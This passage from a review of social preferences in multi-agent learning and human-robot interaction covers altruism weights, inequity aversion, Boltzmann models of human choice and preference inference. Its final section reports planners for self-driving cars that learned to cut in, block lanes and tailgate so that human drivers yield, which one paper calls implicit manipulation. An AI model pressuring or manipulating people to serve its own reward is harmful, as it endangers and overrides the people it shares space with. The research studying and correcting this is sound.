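If the first player switches from mutual cooperation to sacrifice, it loses all 10 of its points and the joint total rises by only 1. Ivanov and colleagues trained each agent on its own reward plus a weight times the other's, raising the weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both agents defected at weights up to 0.3 and cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.9 and above, the first player sacrificed itself. The payoffs in the table imply that the best reply to a cooperator changes at 0.5 and again at about 0.91, so the agents' behaviour changed in the expected order but at slightly lower weights.

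Ivanov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Eldorado, a survival game in which two agents gather food and water and can attack each other to steal supplies. With one of two learning methods, fully social agents let a single agent collect everything, while a weight of 0.5 led to longer lives and a fairer split. With the other method, fully social agents shared and survived without trouble. Each experiment was repeated only three times, but the contrast suggests that the self-sacrifice depended partly on how the agents learned.

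Driving simulations also favoured an intermediate weight. Toghi and colleagues simulated a human-driven car trying to join a busy motorway, using standard mathematical models of driving for the human drivers. Four self-driving cars on the motorway learned from an SVO-weighted reward. The researchers trained cars at many angles, and the angle with the fewest crashes and failed merges lay between 0° and 90°. A car at 90° gives no weight to its own smooth driving, which is presumably part of why it did worse.

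One altruistic car did little to help another car merge. In test runs with new starting positions, 74.4% of merges failed when only one self-driving car was altruistic, compared with 12.2% when all four were. Because Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no car could open a gap alone, the size of this difference is weak evidence about ordinary roads. The average distance travelled also rose, from 269 to 334 metres, although some cars had to slow down for the merging one.

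In a follow-up paper, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, the same group (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a driver's egoism from aggressive driving, such as speeding. A selfish driver may drive cautiously to protect himself. Other driving planners use a narrower "courtesy" term, which counts only the inconvenience the robot car causes a human driver.

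### Combining altruism with fairness

If altruism gets the river cleaned but leaves one agent with all the work, adding a taste for equality is an obvious remedy. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two in one formula:

total = (*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls how much fairness counts. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls, uneven outcomes score lower. With equal weights, payoffs of 9 and 1 score 5 when ρ is 1, the same as payoffs of 5 and 5. When ρ is 1/2, the uneven pair scores 4 and the even pair still scores 5. If rewards are positive, reducing the other agent's reward never raises the score, so this formula avoids the spite that Fehr and Schmidt's formula allows.

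Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times with each method on a version of Cleanup in which the cleaning tool failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode.

| Agents' reward | Runs in which both cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
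| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

When agents shared one average reward, one always ended up cleaning while the other ate. With the combined formula, both agents usually cleaned. Its advantage was smaller when the tool worked normally, with both agents cleaning in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for inequity aversion. The best settings weighted the agent's own reward at only 0.3. When that weight became extremely small, the equality of rewards and the sharing of work both collapsed, despite the fairness term.

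The agents described so far all had direct access to each other's rewards, but a robot working with a person has no such access to the person's. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed that access. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applied the same predictor to the others' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. It then used these estimates in an ordinary social term, such as SVO or inequity aversion. The agents still needed a record of each other's observations and actions during training.

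The simplest test was Escape Room, in which an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If at least three of five agents pull it together, a door opens and everyone standing at the door gets 10 points. The highest possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two stand at the door. Self-maximising agents never learned to pull the lever, because doing so benefits only other agents. The best agents that couldn't see others' rewards reached 17, as did agents that could.

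In a five-agent version of Cleanup, the choice of social term affected how the agents divided the apples and cleaning more than how many apples they collected in total. Mohamed and colleagues trained each design eight times after tuning. The most productive agents saw the others' true rewards and added their average to their own. Together they collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards, and also estimated what each agent was likely to earn next, collected about 12% fewer apples. Each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

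That forward-looking estimate mattered because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. But when each agent could see only a small window of the map, the estimates became misleading and the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating. In a third game, about leaving apples to regrow, agents with access to each other's true rewards produced more, although nearly all the extra went to one agent. So agents can cooperate without seeing each other's rewards, but how well they do depends on how much they can observe and whether they have the same preferences.

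### Inferring the weight from behaviour

An observer who wants to know how much an agent cares about others has to work backwards from its choices. Suppose a robot cooperates with a cooperating partner in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the robot values only those payoffs, it must give its partner's payoff a weight of at least 2/3. If it also gets private satisfaction worth more than 2 points from cooperating, it would cooperate even with a weight of 0.

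Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that watching agents in different groups can separate the two explanations. In their model, an agent maximises its own reward plus a weight times the average reward of the others in its group. When its partners change, its private rewards and its weight stay the same, but the others' rewards change. A wrong guess about the weight can therefore fit the agent's behaviour with one set of partners, but generally not with another. They prove that if each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, an observer can recover its weight exactly and its private rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer sees the agents' full strategies in equilibrium, so they also tested the idea on limited recordings.

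In randomly generated three-player games, the method's error in estimating the weight was 0.024 when it used 200 recordings drawn from four groupings of four agents, and 0.352 when all 200 came from a single group. Random guessing scores 1 on this scale.

They then simulated a kitchen where three mildly antisocial chefs worked in pairs, and used the inferred tastes to build an AI partner with an adjustable weight on its colleague's reward. When the inference used all three pairings, the partner performed almost exactly like one built from the chefs' true tastes. With a rival method that used only one pairing, increasing the partner's altruism did not help the colleague and sometimes harmed them, because the method had counted the chefs' hostility as part of their tastes. All these results come from simulated agents that gave everyone else's reward the same weight. A person may be kinder to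 some colleagues than to others, which would break the method's main assumption.

### Are the two payoffs on the same scale?

All these formulas add or compare two parties' payoffs, which makes sense only if a point means the same for both. In the earlier dilemma, a robot with a weight of 0.2 defects. Recording the partner's payoffs in units a quarter of the size makes those numbers four times as large, which raises the effective weight to 0.8. The robot then cooperates, although nobody has changed its angle.

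At any angle other than 0°, 90° or −90°, the choice of units affects how much each player's outcome counts. Vanderelst and Winfield did not face this problem, because each of their robots counted only one player's outcome. In Toghi and colleagues' simulation, the reward for a successful merge had about ten times the impact of the other terms and dominated what the cars learned. The "best" angle therefore applies only to that set of rewards, and would probably change if the merge reward were smaller.

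Valiente and colleagues normalised measures such as speed before weighting them, which stops a term from dominating just because its numbers are large. But equal normalised payoffs don't mean that two people care equally. If a designer scales everyone's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, one person's mild preference between two cups of tea can count as much as another's preference between safety and injury.

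Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by making an apple worth 2 points to two of their five Cleanup agents and 1 point to the rest. An agent that judges others by its own tastes misjudges anyone who values apples differently. Agents that judged this way still split the rewards more evenly than agents with access to true rewards, and collected a similar total. Neither kind gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

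Inequity aversion requires the two players' payoffs to be even more comparable than altruism does. Adding 5 points to all of the partner's payoffs doesn't change an altruist's choices, because it raises the total for every option by the same amount. But it can put an inequity-averse robot behind when it was ahead, so that it switches from helping its partner to holding the partner back.

### When altruism lowers the joint result

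A fully altruistic robot ignores its own losses, which can make the joint result worse. Suppose two robots can each do a favour that takes 5 points from the giver and gives the receiver 1. Two self-maximising robots do nothing and get 0 each, while two fully altruistic robots both do the favour and get −4 each. At 45° the robots would decline, because the favour lowers their total payoff. A robot does this favour only if it weights the other's payoff more than 5 times as heavily as its own, which means an angle above about 79°.

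Calderone and Oishi found a related problem in games where two players each choose a quantity and their costs are quadratic functions of both choices. If each player minimises only the other's cost, they generally don't settle at the point that minimises the total cost. In some games the equilibrium moves towards infinity as the players' angles change, so adding concern for the other can make a stable interaction unstable.

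The learning experiments give mixed support to the objection. In McKee and colleagues' Cleanup game, mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much as fully altruistic ones, but in HarvestPatch the fully altruistic populations did best. Ivanov and colleagues found that the total harvest in their apple game kept rising as the weight increased to 1, though the split became less equal. But a weight of 1 is only 45° on the ring, so the agent still counts its own payoff in full. To illustrate how self-sacrifice can go wrong, Ivanov and colleagues describe a car that waits indefinitely at a crossroads because this shortens the average journey.

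Altruists can also make things worse when they share a system with self-interested agents. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied road networks in which some cars choose routes for the common good and the rest choose their own fastest route. In the worst case, adding altruistic cars increases total congestion, because the selfish drivers change their routes in response. The potential harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the share approaches none or all. These are worst-case limits, so they don't predict what would happen on a typical network. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, later found conditions under which altruistic drivers are guaranteed to reduce congestion.

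## Predicting what the human will choose

However a robot weighs a person's outcome against its own, it has to score each action by what will follow, and that often depends on something the person has yet to do. Suppose a robot and a person are approaching a pair of doors. She values going left at 3 and going right at 2. The robot gets 5 points if it goes right while she goes left, loses 20 if both go right and collide, and gets 0 by waiting. If *p* is the probability that she goes left, the robot's expected payoff from going right is

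5*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.8, so the robot's decision depends on how it estimates *p*. Its rule for estimating *p* is its human choice model. Some models use only her movements, while others make assumptions about what she wants, what she knows about the robot, or how similar people have behaved.

### Extending her current movement

The simplest model assumes the human will carry on as she is. The e-puck engine used this model, and the shell-game robot added only a guess at the human's destination. Such models need no information about her preferences, and they work well over short periods because people cannot turn or stop instantly. But they attach no probability to their prediction, so in the example the robot would set *p* to either 1 or 0. Before she started moving, it would have no forecast.

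### Boltzmann choice

Boltzmann choice starts from what she wants and allows for mistakes. The probability that she picks an option rises with its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all her options

The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better one. With two options, the probability depends only on the difference in their values, so here P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)).

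| Reliability β | She goes left | She goes right | Robot's expected payoff from going right | Robot's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −7.5 | Wait |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | −1.7 | Wait |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | +3.8 | Go right |

The switch comes at a reliability of about 1.39. Her preferences and the robot's payoffs are the same in every row, so the robot can make a bad mistake by misjudging only her reliability. If it assumes a reliability of 3 when the true figure is 1, it goes right expecting to collide about one time in 20, but collides more than one time in four.

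Some robots therefore estimate β as they watch a person. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that infers where a person is going and how reliably she is heading there. A low β can mean she is erratic or the robot's model of her is poor. Either way, the forecast spreads over more possible movements.

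In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the formula to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and note that it also follows from a model in which working out the best option takes effort. Under Luce's axiom, adding a third option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. This causes problems when options are near-duplicates. If a designer lists the left door as two lanes, each worth 3, the model at reliability 1 predicts that she will go left 84% of the time instead of 73%. The robot's expected payoff from going right then rises from −1.7 to +1.1, so the robot goes right, although neither the doors nor the person has changed.

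### When she responds to the robot

Her values in the example don't account for the robot. Suppose she sees it heading for the right-hand door, and the risk of a collision makes going right worth −5 to her instead of 2. Even at reliability 1, she then goes left more than 99.9% of the time, and the robot's expected payoff from going right is almost 5. The robot should go right only if she has noticed it, and otherwise wait. If it is unsure whether she has noticed, going right has the higher expected payoff when the chance that she has is above about 26%.

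A best-response model goes further and assumes that the human knows what the robot will do and always chooses her best response to it. Some planners for self-driving cars use this assumption to predict that other drivers will make room. The assumption is demanding because the person must notice the robot, predict its actions correctly and never make a mistake. The prediction also becomes circular if the robot is choosing its own best response to her.

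"Level-k" models stop this circular reasoning by limiting how far each party reasons about the other. In a common version, a level-0 person ignores the other party, a level-1 person responds to someone at level 0, and so on. In these terms, each robot in Winfield's pedestrian experiment was at level 1 but treated the other as level 0. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) estimates a person's level while she and a robot jointly control a machine. The method compares the machine's motion with the motion that each level would produce, gives older evidence less and less weight, and picks the robot's best response to what it expects her to do.

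*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) recommends that a robot not assume people hold correct beliefs about what others will do. It suggests modelling a person as a mixture of one process that follows habits and social norms and another that makes Boltzmann choices. In the doors example, a custom of keeping to the right could then outweigh the person's mild preference for the left.

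### Learning from recorded play

A robot can also learn how people behave without any assumption about what they want. In behaviour cloning, researchers train a neural network on recordings of people to predict the next action. The network can pick up habits that designers would not think to write down. But *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) points out that behaviour cloning needs a lot of data from the environment where the robot will work, and that the network may not transfer to another environment. Boltzmann choice needs far less data because it predicts actions largely from their values. Other researchers train their models on simulated partners, which are easy to produce but may not behave like people.

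### Inferring preferences from choices

The same formula can run backwards. Suppose the robot doesn't know which door she prefers. It considers two possibilities equally likely: that she values left at 3 and right at 2, or the reverse. Then she goes left. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possibility is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to what she did:

P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences)

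At reliability 1, her choice had a probability of 73% under the first possibility and 27% under the second, so the robot is now 73% confident that she prefers left. After a second left turn it is 88% confident, and after a third, 95%. At reliability 3, the robot would have reached 95% after a single choice. At reliability 0, it would learn nothing, however many choices it saw.

Robots use this method to work out what a user is trying to do. For shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot assists, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) values each steering movement by how much closer it brings the robot to a possible goal, minus a penalty for effort, and updates the probability of each goal accordingly. Chatbot developers use the same model when they train a system on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and they usually give every judgement the same β. *Mitigating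 Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β so that judgements probably distorted by bias count for less.

A robot cannot work out a person's preferences from her choices alone. If she goes left 73% of the time, she may prefer the left-hand door by 1 point and have a reliability of 1, or prefer it by a third of a point and have a reliability of 3. She may even prefer the right-hand door by 1 point and have a reliability of −1, which means that she tends to choose what she likes least. This last possibility is absurd, but it fits her choices equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. Designers therefore have to assume something about how preferences lead to behaviour, and if they assume wrongly, an altruistic robot could steer her to the door she likes less.

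Mistakes can reveal more about a person's preferences. Someone who never errs goes left every time, whether she prefers it by 1 point or by 10. A Boltzmann chooser with reliability 1 goes left 73% of the time if she prefers it by 1 point and almost always if she prefers it by 10, so how often she goes left indicates how strong her preference is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some problems a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about her preferences, while the full pattern of a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour identifies them exactly.

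They found the same effect with short-sightedness in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap however much he cared about speed. One who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed. With four possible sets of preferences, an observer with the right model gave the true set a typical probability of about 50% after watching the short-sighted driver, but 25%, no better than guessing, after watching the far-sighted one.

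### When the model of the person is wrong

That advantage depends on the robot knowing which mistakes the person makes. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

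In one example, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further off. A short-sighted person walks to the small reward because the larger one is beyond her planning horizon. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that she values the near reward almost as much as the far one, or more. In many cases the robot did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. All these people were simulated, partly because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the robot's answer.

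Psychology suggests biases that a model of human choice might include. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study, applied the theory to people's decisions about whether to compensate for a disturbance that a robot might cause. The theory fitted those decisions about as well as a purely statistical model did, with the advantage that its parameters have a psychological meaning.

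A robot can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If it had known that she saw only one packet, it would have learned nothing from her choice, because she would have bought that packet whatever her preferences were.

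Freedman and colleagues tested five classes of this error in small grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route available to her, and the robot inferred her preferences from a wrong list of the routes she could have taken. Most errors did no harm, and the median loss was zero in every class. The average loss was between −0.04 and 0.23 in four of the classes, but it was 2.06 in the fifth, with a worst case of 24.7. In that class, the robot's list left out some of the person's real options and included a better one that she did not have. In the worst cases, her route was the longest on the robot's list and crossed the most lava, so the robot concluded that she preferred long routes through lava.

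Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards giving the robot a long list of options, because extra options did little harm as long as the best option was really available to the person. This would not have helped with the peanuts, because the robot's list was already longer than the shopper's.

Another weakness of Boltzmann choice is that it treats repeated mistakes as independent, even though people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a person who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot already knows what she values, Boltzmann choice still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first.

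Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

A simplified version of the door example shows the difference. Suppose she has one of two habits, going left nine times out of ten or going right nine times out of ten. She values left at 3 and right at 2, so these habits are worth 2.9 and 2.1 per trip. At reliability 1, the robot starts out 69% confident that she has the left-hand habit. If she then goes right once, the robot puts the chance that she will go right next time at 74%, rising to 90% after four such trips. Under the standard model, the chance would remain 27%.

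In practice, the number of possible policies is enormous. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that produces a different policy for each random input, rewarding it for policies that were successful and varied. They tested its predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The standard Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The new model, which had not trained on human play, adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes and predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning.

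Agents trained to work with the new model also cooperated better than agents trained with the standard one. However, their partner in this test was a network that imitated people. The method also relied on knowing what the players wanted, which is harder in a home kitchen than in a game with a score.

### Trials with human partners

Two studies from 2026 tested agents with people. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used a cooking game in which two players make burritos for a shared reward. Each player sees only a seven-by-seven window of squares, so the partner is often out of sight. Their agent, PIP, never trained with people. The researchers recorded games among 24 trained agents and used the recordings to build a generator of new artificial partners. While PIP learned to play with these partners, a separate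 part of its network learned to predict where the unseen partner was, where it would be up to 20 steps later and what it was likely to do. PIP predicted a hidden partner's location more accurately than a method that extended the partner's last movement, especially just after the partner had left the window.

In the trial, 66 people each played one two-minute game with PIP and one with each of two earlier agents, GAMMA and GOAT. The order was random, and the players did not know which agent was which.

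| Agent | Average reward | People who ranked it first | Rating for predictability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 | 3.33 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 | 3.11 |
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 | 4.83 |

PIP also trained with better artificial partners than the other two, so the human trial cannot show how much of its lead came from prediction. Tests with simulated partners give some idea. In one kitchen, PIP's reward fell from 249 to 182 without its predictions, and to 183 when it used GAMMA's way of generating partners. Adding prediction does not always help. GAMMA's reward fell from 163 to 89 when the researchers made its existing network learn to predict its partner as well. PIP's training also required the partner's true position at every step, which is readily available in a simulator but not in a real workplace.

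Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, started from human behaviour instead. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths cross. Changing speed costs points, the first across gets 50, and a collision costs the pedestrian 150 and the vehicle 100. The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 games among 96 people and drew out three principles:

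- The players make it clear early on who will go first.
- One player claims priority and the other yields, so that they neither both race nor both hold back.
- The player with the better starting position, or with less to lose from a crash, tends to go first.

The researchers wrote these three principles into the instructions for a language model. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions, and 24 new participants played with that network. Together they scored nearly four times as much as people playing with an agent based on plain instructions, and 43% more than pairs of people had scored in the original games. The fourfold difference is partly due to how badly the plain version did. An agent whose instructions simply put avoiding collisions first achieved most of the same gain, and adding the three principles raised its score by 12%.

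Another version of the instructions told the model to infer the other player's intention before acting. Its joint score was slightly below that of the human pairs, which suggests that predicting what the other player wants is not enough to determine who should give way. In games between agents, networks that copied human players scored less than the agent with the three principles. A network trained only on the best human games did worse than one trained on all of them, probably because the best games included no examples of players recovering from a bad start.

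### Reading more into a move

All these methods treat a person's action as a clue to what she wants or will do next. But people also act to tell a partner something, and partners notice this. The card game Hanabi lets us measure this effect. Two players build stacks of cards in order, and each can see the other's cards but not their own. Players can tell a partner about the partner's hand only by giving a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. If someone plays a card that does not fit, the team loses a life.

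In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the chance that each played card would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. In one example, a card could be any of eight unseen cards, three of which could be played successfully, so playing it had a 62.5% chance of failing. They compared these predictions with the actual results.

| Player and partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points (before rounding) |
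|---|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Human with AI | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| AI with AI | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People playing with people failed about a sixth as often as the literal content of the hints implied. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual and implied failure rates should be zero in the long run if the partner's choices carry only their literal content, the shuffle is fair and the player uses only what the game shows. The human result is therefore good evidence that partners conveyed more than they literally said, but it does not measure how much more or show which conventions they used. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap.

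The AI pairs in the table were simple rule-based agents. In 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so no gap was possible. Other agents, trained to interpret a partner's past actions at increasing depth, had gaps of up to 21.7 points. The gap for human players also depended on their AI partner. The literal chance that their cards would fail was similar with each partner, between 38% and 41%. But their cards failed 14.4% of the time with an agent called Full, which chose hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34.4% of the time with one called Outer, which did not.

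At the doors, the person might step left early to show the robot that the right-hand side is free. If the robot treats this only as evidence of how much she likes the left-hand door, it learns less than a human partner would. She may also read meaning into the robot's movements. If it pauses to recompute its scores, she could think it is letting her go first.

### What a better forecast is worth

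PIP shared a reward with its partner, so its predictions helped both of them. But Yang, Jeong and colleagues kept the predictor's training separate from the reward. As in the shell game, the same kind of predictor could therefore serve an agent with any other goal.

A robot that guesses at random which door the person will use is right half the time. A robot with an accurate Boltzmann model of her choices is right 73% of the time if her reliability is 1 and 95% if it is 3. An altruistic robot could use this forecast to open the door for her, and an aggressive one to lock the door before she arrived.

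The self-maximising robot also gains from estimating her reliability correctly. If her reliability is 3 but the robot assumes 1, it waits and misses an average of 3.8 points each time they meet. If her reliability is 1 but it assumes 3, it goes right and loses an average of 1.7 points. Correcting the second mistake also spares her a collision, but only because the robot loses so many points when they collide. If it lost 1 point instead of 20, it would go right at every reliability in the table, however well it could predict that she would be in the way.

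## Who adapts to whom: influence between robot and human

A robot has more power over a person when it can predict how she will react to it. A self-driving car that expects a driver to brake for it can plan to use the space she will leave, so she ends up adapting to the car. The person can also influence the robot, when her moves determine what it does next. Researchers have built both kinds of influence into robots' scores and rewards, and each can help or harm the person.

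### Planning around a driver's reaction

Self-driving cars have traditionally treated human drivers as moving obstacles, predicting each driver's path and staying out of the way. Dragan (2017) notes in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that such a car may never merge onto a motorway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign.

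Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that expects drivers to react. For each plan *r* that the car could follow, it computes the plan *h* that would then serve the driver best:

*B*(*r*) = the *h* that maximises *R*_human(*r*, *h*)

The car then chooses the plan that earns it the most once she has responded:

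chosen plan = the *r* that maximises *R*_robot(*r*, *B*(*r*))

The researchers estimated the driver's reward function, *R*_human, beforehand from recordings of people driving. The car replans after each step.

Suppose the car is trying to move into a lane where a driver is coming up from behind. The payoffs in this example are invented. If the car merges ahead of her and she brakes, it gets 4 and she loses 3. If she doesn't brake, they collide, the car loses 20 and she loses 50. If the car waits until she has passed, it gets 1 and she loses nothing.

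A planner that treats the human driver as an obstacle predicts that she will keep her speed, so it scores merging at −20 and waits. A best-response planner predicts that she will slow down, because she would rather lose 3 points than 50, so it scores merging at 4 and pushes in. Its score does not reward making her worse off, and neither did the score of the self-maximising robot that blocked its partner in the shell game.

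The same reasoning rules out mutual giving way in the corridor game of Chicken, where it was worth 3 to each side. The person's best response is to push ahead if the robot gives way, which leaves the robot with 1, and to give way if the robot pushes ahead, which leaves it with 4. A best-response planner compares only these two outcomes, so it pushes ahead, and the two collide if she plans the same way.

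Sadigh and colleagues' car merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and reversed slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres as signals. On a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues show that a version of the car that predicts the driver will brake merges ahead of her, while a version that treats her as an obstacle merges behind.

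Dragan reports that when people drove alongside the car in a simulator, it earned significantly more reward than a car that treated them as obstacles. This was the car's own reward, so the result isn't evidence that the drivers gained too. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting manoeuvres as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer".

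The same nested calculation can also benefit the person. Dragan describes a robot that hands someone a mug to put on a shelf. People tend to take a mug in whatever way is comfortable at the time, even if they then have to twist an arm or change their grip to put it down. The robot predicts this and holds the mug so that the easiest grasp also works well at the shelf. The robot plans its influence on the person, as the car does with the driver, but the reward it maximises is the person's comfort.

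Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, applied the method to increasing road capacity, a goal that concerns everyone on the road. They assume that self-driving cars can follow each other more closely than they can follow human drivers, so a road holds more traffic when these cars travel in groups. To form a group, a self-driving car might slow down in front of a driver until she loses patience and changes lanes. They write that such planning can implicitly "manipulate" the driver.

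They also prove limits on the benefit. The best arrangement of cars at most doubles the road's capacity compared with the worst way of dividing them between lanes. Once the cars are in the best lanes, reordering them within a lane adds at most another 20% on a three-lane road. A designer could use these limits to judge whether a manoeuvre is worth the trouble it causes, but capacity does not measure that trouble.

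### When the driver does not respond as planned

The nested calculation assumes the driver is certain to brake. With the payoffs above, merging is worth more on average than waiting only if she is more than 87.5% likely to brake. She may not brake if she is looking at her phone or expects the car to back off, and then merging is a mistake even for a car designed only to maximise its own payoff.

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) objects that the method treats the human as a pure follower, who takes the car's plan as fixed instead of trying to change it. It adds that the human could realistically know the plan only a very short time ahead.

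In one simulation, a self-driving car started behind a human-driven car in the next lane and had to merge in front of it. When the planner included the driver's predicted response to each small change of course, the self-driving car merged before it had passed her, and the two cars collided. In another test, the driver kept to a slow, steady speed. A planner that predicted she would accelerate out of the way had to brake abruptly, and it made the same prediction each time it replanned.

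Their own planner looks five seconds ahead with a simplified model of the road, in which each driver can keep reacting to the other. It models the human with Boltzmann choice, which allows for mistakes. A detailed planner then handles the next half-second, without the influence calculation that had caused the collision. With both planners, the car completed merges and overtaking manoeuvres that it could not complete with the detailed planner alone.

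The better model of the driver's reactions made the car safer, but the car still put pressure on her. In one version, it drove up close behind her because it predicted that she would have a reason to move over, and it changed lanes itself if she didn't. Its reward favoured being ahead of her, and Fisac and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as successful if the car ended up in front.

The car's confidence in its model also affected whether it overtook the driver. It overtook her when her reliability parameter was 1 but stayed behind when the value was below 0.3, because she was then more likely to do something unexpected and cause a collision.

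### Charging the robot for the trouble it causes

As planners got better at using people's reactions, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed, their cars began to cut drivers off and edge forward at junctions to go first. Their remedy was to keep the prediction and change the score. They add a courtesy term that charges the car for the cost it imposes on a driver:

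total cost = car's own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = max(0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in a comparison case)

The weight λ sets how much the driver's inconvenience counts. In the merge above, her inconvenience is 0 in the comparison case, where she continues undisturbed, and 3 if the car merges, so merging scores 4 − 3λ. Waiting scores 1, so at a weight of 1/2 the car still merges, with a score of 2.5. The two options tie at a weight of 1, and above that the car yields.

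Sun and colleagues propose three comparison cases: the car is not on the road, the car does everything it can to help her, or the car continues as before. All three give the same answer for the merge, but they differ when she wants to turn right into a road and the robot car is approaching from her left. Suppose that going first is again worth 4 to the car and lowers her score by 3, while slowing down for her is worth 1 to the car and leaves her score unchanged.

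| Comparison case | Her cost in that case | Charge for going first | Charge for slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is not there | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The car does all it can to help | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The car continues as before | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the top two comparisons, the car slows down once λ is above 1. With the last, it goes first however large λ is, because she would have had to wait for it anyway. Sun and colleagues' simulations gave the same results. The designer's choice of comparison therefore decides who has a claim to the road, and increasing λ cannot make up for that choice.

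They penalise the car only for added cost because they think a car penalised for all of a driver's costs, including those it did not cause, might be too cautious. However, subtracting a fixed comparison cost reduces the penalty for every option equally, so by itself it never changes the car's choice. The choice can change only because the penalty cannot fall below zero, which means the car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the comparison case. If the comparison is a car that does all it can to help, she can never be better off than in that case. The floor then never applies, and the courteous car chooses exactly as an altruist with weight λ on her payoff would.

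In the lane-changing simulations, a larger λ made the car leave a bigger gap in front of the driver, so she braked less. When she was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her instead. At a junction, the selfish car turned left across her path and made her brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle until she had passed.

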